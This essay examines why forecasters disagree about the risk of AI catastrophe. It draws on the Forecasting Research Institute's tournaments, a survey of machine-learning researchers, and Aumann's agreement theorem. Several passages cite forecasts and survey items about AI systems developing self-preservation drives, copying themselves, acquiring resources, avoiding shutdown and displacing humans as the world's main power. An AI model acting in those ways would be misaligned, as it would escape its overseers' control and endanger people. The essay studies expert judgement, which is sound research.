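Skill at forecasting ordinary questions doesn't seem to determine a forecaster's estimate of AI risk. A July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reported by Hindustan Times, suggested that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. Yet the leading models that FRI questioned in September gave a far higher probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 than the superforecasters did, though these may not have been the systems in the July analysis.

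Machine-learning researchers know how the technology works and what is about to change. Karger told 80,000 Hours that this is a reason to prefer their forecasts to those of superforecasters if AI is moving so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, since superforecasters built their track record in more normal times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of these researchers, recommends using their forecasts alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting specialists. The participants have no known skill at forecasting, and the wording of the questions changed their answers substantially, but the average of many rough guesses can still be fairly accurate.

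Safety specialists have studied the disputed question itself, often for years. Most machine-learning researchers haven't, and people who know how to build a system don't necessarily know how it could go wrong. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who aren't necessarily experts in cybersecurity. But years of study may only have made the specialists experts in Goldman's weak sense.

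### What the first results showed

The 2022 tournament allows a direct comparison between superforecasters and domain experts. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known, covering AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the middle forecaster and one at the 57th percentile. The difference was not statistically significant.

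Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A typical member of the public would have ranked around the third percentile among the participants. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

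Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. So an onlooker would have gained far more by combining people's forecasts than by picking the right group. The combined forecasts were still no more accurate than trend extrapolation, though there was weak evidence that they were more accurate than the no-change rule.

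FRI then checked whether participants who made more accurate short-term forecasts were more or less worried about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither pessimists nor optimists can claim that the best short-term forecasters agree with them.

Karger had expected an unclear result. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that people who disagreed about the long-run risks had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. If a pessimist and an optimist both give an event a 60% chance, its outcome can't show which of them is the better judge. The study also had at most 169 people, so a correlation had to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a weaker one.

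### Four surprises about AI

Superforecasters and domain experts tied overall, but their accuracy differed on AI. AI did better than most participants expected on three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters were further off than domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group assigned to the actual results.

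| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

If we treat the four results as independent, multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress would then be about 98% sure that it was the experts, which is much too confident.

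All four results depended largely on how fast AI models improved. A superforecaster who gave the MATH result a 9.3% chance might well have raised her other forecasts if she had known it would happen. At the extreme, suppose each group thought the less likely results could happen only if the more likely ones did. Then the chance of all four is the chance of the least likely one, the olympiad gold. That gives 8.6% against 2.3%, a ratio of only 3.7 to 1.

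The true figure may lie outside the range of 3.7 to 65. If only the superforecasters saw the results as linked in this way, and the experts treated them as independent, then the superforecasters gave all four results a 2.3% chance of happening together and the experts gave them only 0.2%. The superforecasters would then be ahead by more than ten to one. That is unlikely, but the forecasts can't rule it out because participants forecast each question separately.

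Multiplying figures that summarize a group can also give a probability that doesn't represent its members. Suppose half of a group gives each of four results a 50% chance and the other half gives each 1%. The group average for each result is 25.5%, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.4%. But if each member first multiplies her own four forecasts, the average of those products is 3.1%, more than seven times as high. The experts' higher averages may likewise come from a few people who expected rapid progress, and may not reflect what the typical expert thinks.

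The experts may have been more accurate on AI simply because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which brought them closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

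Even if the experts are better at predicting AI progress, that is little evidence about catastrophe by 2100. Most of the gap between the two groups remained when FRI asked them in 2022 to assume that AGI would arrive. So even if the benchmark results had convinced every superforecaster that AGI was coming, the two groups could still have disagreed about how dangerous it would be.

### Do the optimists know the arguments?

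Pessimists sometimes say that optimists would worry more if they knew the research on AI safety. To test this, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About one in ten replied, and he ended up with 111 participants. Around two thirds of them were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom he recruited through a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

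Participants rated their familiarity with four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, then said how much they agreed with nine statements. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

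These are the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" outlooks. They are patterns among beliefs and could appear even if people were spread evenly between the two, so they don't show that there are two separate groups. Many people hold parts of both. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

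Many of Field's participants knew little about AI safety, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger on whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

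Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But the cause could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the concepts. Similarly, people who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde probably believe in astrology more often than those who can't, but that doesn't show that sceptics doubt astrology because they haven't studied it.

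The few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. On a five-point scale, their agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's. Suppose they also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher, and that familiarity ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Then the gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference within either group. Safety researchers chose to work on AI safety, so their concern may well have come before their familiarity with the concept.

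Field also randomly assigned each participant a short reading, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. This was the only part of the survey that could have shown that learning causes concern, although a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing the literature. People became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to show that the readings had any effect.

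People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. About half the participants agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. And the safety researchers knew less than others about some machine-learning concepts, so LeCun could use the same kind of evidence to argue that people are alarmed because they are unfamiliar with engineering.

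### Who joins each side, and who pays them

AI safety attracts people who were already worried, and companies that build AI attract people who think building it is acceptable. Some people who change their minds leave, as Jacob Coxon did. The results of a survey of either profession therefore depend partly on how the evidence affects people's views and partly on who joined and stayed.

The tournament had selection problems. Karger told 80,000 Hours that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. If both effects mattered, the participating superforecasters were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the participating experts were less worried than experts in general, so the real gap between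 the two groups is wider than the tournament showed.

Money can also affect judgement, even when people are sincere. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that difference could come from which drugs the companies chose to study, but it is still a good reason to ask who paid for a reassuring result.

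Engineers who own shares in an AI company gain if people believe its products are safe, while safety researchers may lose their grants if funders stop believing in the danger. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders to attract funding. Optimists can fairly raise this worry about AI safety, as Ng does about AI companies' warnings, and pessimists can raise it about the much larger business of building AI.

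Superforecasters probably have less money at stake, but their work may encourage a different bias. When people forecast many questions on which little changes, they will score well if they habitually expect little change. That habit would also make them slow to see an unprecedented disaster coming.

Goldman says that an onlooker with nothing else to go on may trust an unbiased expert over a biased one. With AI, the onlooker would mostly be choosing between experts with different biases, and knowing that experts are biased doesn't tell him how large their errors are. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies, who had the most obvious reason to exaggerate, overestimated it only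 slightly. An onlooker who had ignored them because of their interests would have made worse predictions.

Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk. He does say, though, that his own forecasts were too slow. A conclusion is better evidence when it threatens a person's income than when it protects it, as when a safety researcher decides that the danger is small or a chip maker decides that it is large.

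### Why "neither" doesn't mean "equal"

This evidence doesn't show that either pessimists or optimists are the better judges of AI catastrophe, or that they are peers. Christensen's diners know from their shared record that they are peers. The tournament provides similar evidence that superforecasters and experts are peers on 38 short-term questions. Nobody has comparable evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, and the few results on AI alone weakly favor the experts.

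An onlooker can learn more from events when he doesn't know which of two experts is the better judge than when he knows they are equally good. Suppose he knows that a pessimist and an optimist each get 70% of their predictions right. If the pessimist is right about the next event and the optimist is wrong, he should still trust them equally. Now suppose he knows that one gets 80% right and the other 60%, but not which is which. He should again trust them equally at first. But if their errors are independent, one event that the pessimist gets right and the optimist gets wrong raises the chance that the pessimist is the better judge to 73%, and a second such event raises it to 88%. If he had mistaken his ignorance for evidence that they were equally good, he would have kept trusting them equally after both events.

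A participant is in a similar position. A pessimist who sets aside her own reasoning about AI has little reason to think she is a better judge than the optimist, so on Elga's view she should still move toward him. But she should be more willing to revise the weight she gives him than she would be if she knew he was her peer.

The experts and the superforecasters could also be equally unreliable. Karger warns that the true risk may not lie between their estimates. It could be lower than both if people exaggerate very small probabilities, or higher than both if everyone is slow to see how fast AI is changing. Both groups erred in the same direction on the four AI questions. Each of the four results happened, although any average of the groups' forecasts would have given it less than an even chance.

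## What happened when the two sides were brought together

If neither side is clearly the better judge, an obvious remedy is to let them compare reasons until one persuades the other, or until both understand why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried this twice, first in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which covered AI among several dangers, and then in a 2023 project on AI alone.

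### The 2022 tournament

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of posts by the organisers, must have those two numbers the wrong way round, because it lists only 80 superforecasters and 88 answered the question on extinction by 2100.

Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each mixed team also read another team's written reasons. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

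The organisers paid for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve soon, and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Neither payment works for a forecast of human extinction by 2100, since nobody could collect the prize. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research first identified superforecasters, had worked on this problem with colleagues before the tournament. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The organisers can calculate these scores as soon as all the forecasts are in.

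The tournament gave people points for predicting other people's forecasts, on the theory that if the others are skilled and trying to find the truth, the best way to predict their answer is to look for the truth yourself. But someone who thinks everybody else is wrong earns more by predicting their mistake than by reporting her own view, so the tournament also asked people for their own forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. They lost points for this, but that doesn't show that their own estimates were too high.

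After four months, neither side had changed the other's views much. The experts' median estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

### Complaints about the tournament

Scott Alexander reviewed the tournament's results on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2023. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, so the tournament's figures were awkward for him. He looked for reasons to dismiss them and rejected the first two he considered.

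One reason to doubt the forecasts was that the lack of a prize for correctly predicting extinction might push them down. Alexander replied that most of the prize money was for other things, and that a forecaster gains almost nothing by moving an answer between 0.4% and 3%. The other reason for doubt was that the participants might be bad at forecasting. But the two groups gave similar and sensible answers where there was plenty of past data, for example on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

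Alexander took a third complaint more seriously. He quoted at length from an account of taking part by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions (the total of 172 presumably counts their parts separately). They asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, but he wanted to spend the time on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

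Many superforecasters told McCluskey that recent AI progress looked like the hype of earlier decades. He had spent so much time among people who disagreed that he had mostly forgotten anyone intelligent believed this, and he had no good answer ready. His main success was with a man who thought it a mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. Another participant, Damien Laird, reported that his team's discussions dwindled over the months.

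Alexander's last complaint was that the tournament was out of date, because it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for an AI catastrophe had since risen from 6% to 15%. He calculated that if the superforecasters had raised their estimate in the same proportion, they would now say about 5%. He doubted that they would, because most of them already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about its dangers. His doubt looks justified, since their median had hardly risen by 2026.

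In the end Alexander lowered his own estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He thought the tournament could justify 5% at most. If we treat his new estimate as a weighted average of 33% and 5%, he gave the tournament between 29% and 46% of the weight. He went no lower largely because the optimists' arguments, as McCluskey described them, seemed to him like ones he had already heard and found poor. Kelly allows this kind of discounting, but Alexander was relying on a second-hand account from someone on his own side.

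### Eight weeks on AI alone

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 optimists and 11 pessimists for a second study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. The optimists were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. All had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The pessimists were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected each to put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%.

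The two groups wrote to one another on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The staff and participants together came up with roughly 250 possible cruxes.

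The table shows how likely each group thought an existential catastrophe from AI was by 2100. In the study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Pessimists | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

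Almost all the change, measured in percentage points, came from the pessimists. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the optimists, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The optimists' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it is hard to say that the group moved toward the pessimists.

The pessimists' reasons for lowering their estimates make the convergence look even weaker. Three of the six who did so credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4 that March. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20%, and from 21% to 18%, a total of 38 percentage points, or about three quarters of the whole group's decline. The person who went from 60% to 30% accounted for more than half of the group's decline, and said that the change in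 public mood was only part of the reason.

The fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The fifth had come to think that an AI takeover was somewhat more likely to leave people alive, and the sixth gave no reason. So at most a few of the 22 people can have changed their views much because of what the other side told them.

These numbers come from a group of only 11 people, so the median is the sixth-highest answer, and one or two people can shift it. Because FRI had picked people who disagreed strongly, they may also have been harder to persuade than the many people whose views fall in between. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the study and also funds work on AI safety, recommended the first pessimists. FRI then searched more widely, but the group may still represent one network's view of the danger better than the views of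 worried experts in general.

### Did they fail to understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the groups kept disagreeing. The first, which Alexander and McCluskey had suggested, was that people had not spent enough time on the other side's best arguments.

The second study tested this much better than the tournament did. The median optimist worked on it for 80 hours and the median pessimist for 31. Before it began, FRI asked the optimists to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why AI could make this the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk, including one from Google DeepMind. If a lack of exposure to the pessimists' case had kept the superforecasters' estimates low in 2022, these optimists should have raised theirs a good deal.

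At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave mostly the same lists. Pessimists knew that the optimists thought killing every human would be extremely hard and that the case for doom was mostly theoretical, while optimists knew that the pessimists thought nobody knew how to control a very capable AI and that competition would make its developers careless.

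The optimists were much more likely than the pessimists to cite the need to prepare for terrible outcomes, even unlikely ones, as one of the pessimists' best arguments. The pessimists rarely gave this reason themselves, presumably because they didn't think the outcome was unlikely. An optimist who hears "this is likely" as "this would be very bad, so be careful" can agree without changing his estimate.

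Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this first explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because a person can list an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 optimists and six of the 11 pessimists were satisfied with the other group as partners. A stricter test would be to ask readers to tell genuine arguments from imitations written by the other side.

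FRI let participants choose how long to work, within limits, and the pessimists worked fewer hours. It also gave only the optimists extra reading. The study is therefore better evidence of whether optimists change their minds after hearing the case for alarm than of whether pessimists do after hearing the case for calm. Some critics of the tournament had suspected that the experts talked too much to people who agreed with them, and the pessimists' 31 hours were a shorter test of that suspicion.

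The second study largely answers the complaint about timing, because it took place after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also answers the complaint about weak advocates, because people who took the danger seriously had picked or approved the pessimists. It only partly meets McCluskey's wish to discuss the central questions. Participants discussed how fast AI would improve and what goals it would have, but most of the formal forecasting was about events that would be settled by 2030.

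### Do they disagree about the next few years?

The second explanation was that the groups disagreed about the long-run danger because they expected different things from AI in the near future. But most of the disagreement remained when they assumed the same events by 2030. The question that did most to bring a typical pair together would have closed only about 5% of their gap on average.

The groups expected different things in the near term. In a quick forecast, for instance, the median pessimist gave a 40% chance that evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, while the median optimist gave 1%. But most people barely changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe when Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to suppose that a particular event had happened.

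This result assumes that participants can predict their own reactions, which the study gives some reason to doubt. The pessimists generally said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet within the same eight weeks three of them lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI, including the one whose estimate halved. The participants also considered the events one at a time. If several surprising events happened together, participants could well react more strongly than the sum of their answers suggests.

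### Do they disagree about the more distant future?

The third explanation was that the groups expected different things in the long run, though they agreed on one important point. The median optimist gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the median pessimist gave 88%.

The two sides disagreed about what would follow. FRI asked them when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among pessimists and 2450 among optimists. Three of the 11 optimists said it would never happen.

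The optimists expected such capable AI by 2100 but thought it would need another 350 years to take charge. They explained that the last few per cent of tasks might still need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots would lag behind software, and that AI without good robots would struggle to gain control of physical resources. Finally, they gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but that people would not use it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision, while the pessimists gave that outcome 4%.

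At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of harms caused by AI or by people misusing it: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The table gives the median chance that at least one of them happens in each period.

| | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
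| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Over a thousand years, the optimists put the chance of serious harm at 30% and the pessimists at 40%. (The optimists' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because the median answer in each row can come from a different person.) On this measure, the groups nearly agree about how likely AI is to cause serious harm and disagree mainly about when.

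The agreement is less impressive once the totals are broken down. For extinction before 2100, the pessimists' medians were 12% for an AI causing it intentionally, 3% for an AI causing it by accident and 0.5% for people causing it by misusing AI. Those add up to 15.5%, a large part of their 35% total. The optimists' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%, which add up to less than a hundredth of their 7.6% total. They were mostly worried about other things, and gave a higher chance than the pessimists (4% against 2%) that people would use AI in ways that made human life much worse.

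The disagreement extends beyond whether a few people would survive. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median pessimist said 32% and the median optimist said 1%. The ratio between these estimates is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, where it was more than 160, but it is still large.

The wider survey shows that the optimists were more concerned about AI than someone who saw only their 0.12% estimate would guess. Several of them objected to being called sceptics and said that even a 1% risk would be high. One thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. The group also gave a 7.6% chance of some very serious AI-caused harm this century.

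The two groups' long-run expectations only partly explain their disagreement, though. Saying that one group expects AI to gain power late and the other expects it early largely describes the disagreement in more detail. We still need to know why people who had read the same material came to expect such different futures.

### Different ideas of what normally happens

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation was that the groups disagree about more than AI. The optimists tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that confident theories about the future usually fail, while the pessimists tended to start from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

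Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The optimists thought it was the claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will die out within a lifetime, while the pessimists thought it was the claim that people will go on living safely beside machines much more intelligent than they are.

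One pessimist noticed that people's outlook affects how they calculate the risk. Suppose the future depends on five separate developments, each with an even chance of going well. If humanity dies out only when all five go badly, the risk is about 3%. If humanity survives only when all five go well, the risk is about 97%. Optimists mostly reasoned in the first way and pessimists in the second, and each side complained that the other was relying on a long chain of unlikely events. Which calculation is right depends on whether one success is enough to save humanity or one failure is enough to end it, which is a question about AI as well as outlook.

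The groups also differed about whose opinions counted. FRI asked how participants' views would change if, by 2030, several well-known researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue what its makers intend) halved their estimates of the risk. The pessimists would have found this one of the most persuasive events on the list, but seven of the nine optimists who answered said it would make no difference to them. The optimists would have changed their views most if other superforecasters had become more worried. Participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only for a good reason, so the change would itself be evidence, but they did not extend that trust to the other side.

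This explanation fits the lack of convergence better than the others do, but the evidence for it is also the least rigorous. It rests mainly on what Rosenberg and colleagues noticed in the discussions, and they say a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. They also noticed that the optimists met deadlines more reliably and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality plays a part. Nobody tested this, and the pessimists could just as easily have spent less time because they had busier jobs.

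### What another attempt could change

The report's subtitle described it as exploring the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, explores the "limits" of the method.

The original report suggests that future collaborations could involve a smaller group of people who work especially well together, give them research assistants, and have them meet in person over a longer period. Recruiting some people from the middle of the range and giving both sides the same amount of reading would also help. Someone who puts the risk at 3% may see what is persuasive in both outlooks, and could perhaps explain each side's view to the other better than its own supporters do.

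More time together may achieve little if the participants have no new facts to discuss. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two groups began with different assumptions and got hardly any new evidence about how AI will develop from eight weeks of reading each other's comments.

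## Whether lasting disagreement means that someone is reasoning badly

After eight weeks of argument, the optimists and pessimists in the second study still gave estimates of the risk that differed by more than a factor of a hundred. A well-known theorem seems to imply that this could not happen if everyone had reasoned properly. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people cannot hold different credences in the same claim if they start from the same prior probabilities and their credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

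### The theorem and an example

A person's prior is the set of credences she would have before learning anything relevant. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on without end. Let P be a prior that two people share, A the disputed claim, and E₁ and E₂ what each of them has learned. Their credences are

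x = P(A | E₁) and y = P(A | E₂),

where the bar means "given". According to the theorem, if x and y are common knowledge, then x = y.

To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between the two. C leaves open several possibilities about what the first person has learned, but her credence must be x under each of them, or x would not be common knowledge. Averaging her credence over these possibilities gives x, so P(A | C) = x. The same reasoning about the second person gives P(A | C) = y, so x = y.

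People rarely start with common knowledge of each other's credences, but they can reach it by talking. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people with a shared prior will eventually agree if they keep announcing and revising their credences, as long as each could have learned only finitely many things.

Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Maya and Tom each estimate the probability that it is 3 or 4. Maya's screen shows only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Tom's shows only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows how the other's screen works. The number is 1, so Maya sees "1–3" and starts at 1/3, while Tom sees "1–4" and starts at 1/2. They take turns announcing their probabilities and say nothing else.

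| Turn | Speaker | Credence | What the listener can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, because she would have said 0 |
| 2 | Tom | 1/2 | 5 and 6, because he would have said 0 |
| 3 | Maya | 1/3 | 4, because she would have said 1 |
| 4 | Tom | 1/3 | Nothing more; they agree |

On turns 2 and 3, Maya and Tom each hear the other disagree and repeat their original answers. Although this looks stubborn, Tom learns from Maya's second answer that she didn't see "4–6", which he couldn't learn from her first. If she had seen it, his answer would have made her certain that the number was 4.

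Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can rationally repeat conflicting numbers like this for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), proved that any finite record of two people's credences could be the beginning of a rational exchange, provided nobody claims to be certain. So the AI forecasters' failure to move doesn't prove that anyone was irrational. But this is a weak defence, because the long stalemates depend on carefully chosen priors. With almost any other shared prior, the two people agree after a single step.

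### Cowen and Hanson's accusation

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews the research that followed Aumann's paper and finds that most of his assumptions can be relaxed. People don't need to know each other's exact credences if they are mutually aware that one person's is at least as high as the other's. They may be slightly unsure of each other's honesty, in which case their credences can differ slightly. They can even be biased, as long as some part of them corrects for it, like a chief executive who allows for her staff's exaggerations before making an official statement.

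Cowen and Hanson also describe a test that people in real arguments nearly always fail. If John says that a car is six years old and Mary replies that it is three, she can usually predict that his next estimate will be above three. If they were ideal reasoners with a shared prior, her best public guess at his next estimate would be three, because he would already have learned all he could from her answer.

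By this test, the AI discussions in the 2023 study were nothing like an ideal exchange. A pessimist who had just said 20% could safely predict that the next optimist would name a much lower number, and nobody swapped positions. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, says he often sees two people arguing furiously at a blackboard, and five minutes later they have swapped positions and are arguing even more furiously. He thinks rational disagreement should look like this, and that gradually conceding points to each other is more like haggling.

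Cowen and Hanson look for the cause of ordinary disagreements in people's priors, because the shared prior is the assumption that can't be relaxed. Human DNA has far too little room to give people a separate opinion on every topic they will later argue about, but people could be born with a tendency to think that they reason better than others. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. If everyone has this tendency, chance influences, such as a person's mood when she first hears about a subject, can produce any number of disagreements that discussion doesn't remove.

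Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest, in the sense that people criticise others for flattering themselves in this way but do it too, usually without noticing. They estimate that if even one academic in ten thousand avoided this fault, about ten pairs of academics should have stopped having such disagreements with each other. They know of no such pairs, except perhaps in some cult-like or fan-like relationships.

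I find Cowen and Hanson's evidence that people flatter themselves convincing, but their charge of dishonesty is harder to apply to the AI dispute. Someone can object to a school administrator giving his own son a prize without agreeing to give up her own view whenever an equally able person disagrees. A pessimist who takes Kelly's steadfast position would say that she trusts a particular argument and doesn't claim to be the better reasoner. Cowen and Hanson could reply that the optimist trusts his argument too, and that each still has to explain why the other's judgement counts for so little.

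### Which assumptions fail in the AI studies

The differences in outlook that Rosenberg and colleagues recorded mainly concern Aumann's assumption of a shared prior. The optimists started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the pessimists from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Both sides knew both histories, which in Aumann's terms are evidence and not part of anyone's prior. But each side brought its own view of how well each history applies to AI, and the pessimists were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. This is the closest thing in the studies to a difference in priors, because both sides could know all the same facts and still differ in these ways.

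An optimist might therefore say that he has a different prior. Cowen and Hanson would ask him where he got it. Suppose he thinks he would share the pessimists' outlook if he had happened to train in AI safety, and that the accident that led him to another field had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. Then he has little reason to favour his own outlook. A pessimist who came to the subject through a friend or a chance lecture has the same problem.

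Even a shared prior might not be enough to guarantee agreement. Lederman shows in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the theorem also requires people to have common knowledge of which prior they share and that each of them revises it correctly. He constructs cases where people share a prior and know each other's credences, but still differ because one of these conditions fails. The 22 people, who met through a research project, are unlikely to have had common knowledge of either.

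**Common knowledge of credences.** Some participants in the 2022 tournament misjudged one another's forecasts, so they can't have had common knowledge of them. But the participants in the second study hardly have this excuse. The Forecasting Research Institute had put them into a concerned group and a skeptical group, so everyone could tell whose estimates were higher, and the relaxed version of the theorem requires little more than that. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) report in *Diverging Opinions* that disagreements elsewhere persist even when they are commonly known.

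The assumption that each side trusts the other's reasoning clearly failed. Most of the optimists said they would not change their estimates at all if leading alignment researchers halved theirs. The pessimists lowered their estimates only slightly, which also implies a lot of distrust. Suppose a pessimist would lower her estimate from 25% to 10% if she were sure the optimist was reasoning well, and keep it at 25% if she were sure he wasn't. If she lowers it to 20%, she must think there is a two in three chance that he is reasoning badly (⅔ × 25% + ⅓ × 10% = 20%). Most of the actual decline in the pessimists' estimates had other causes, so their distrust was probably even greater.

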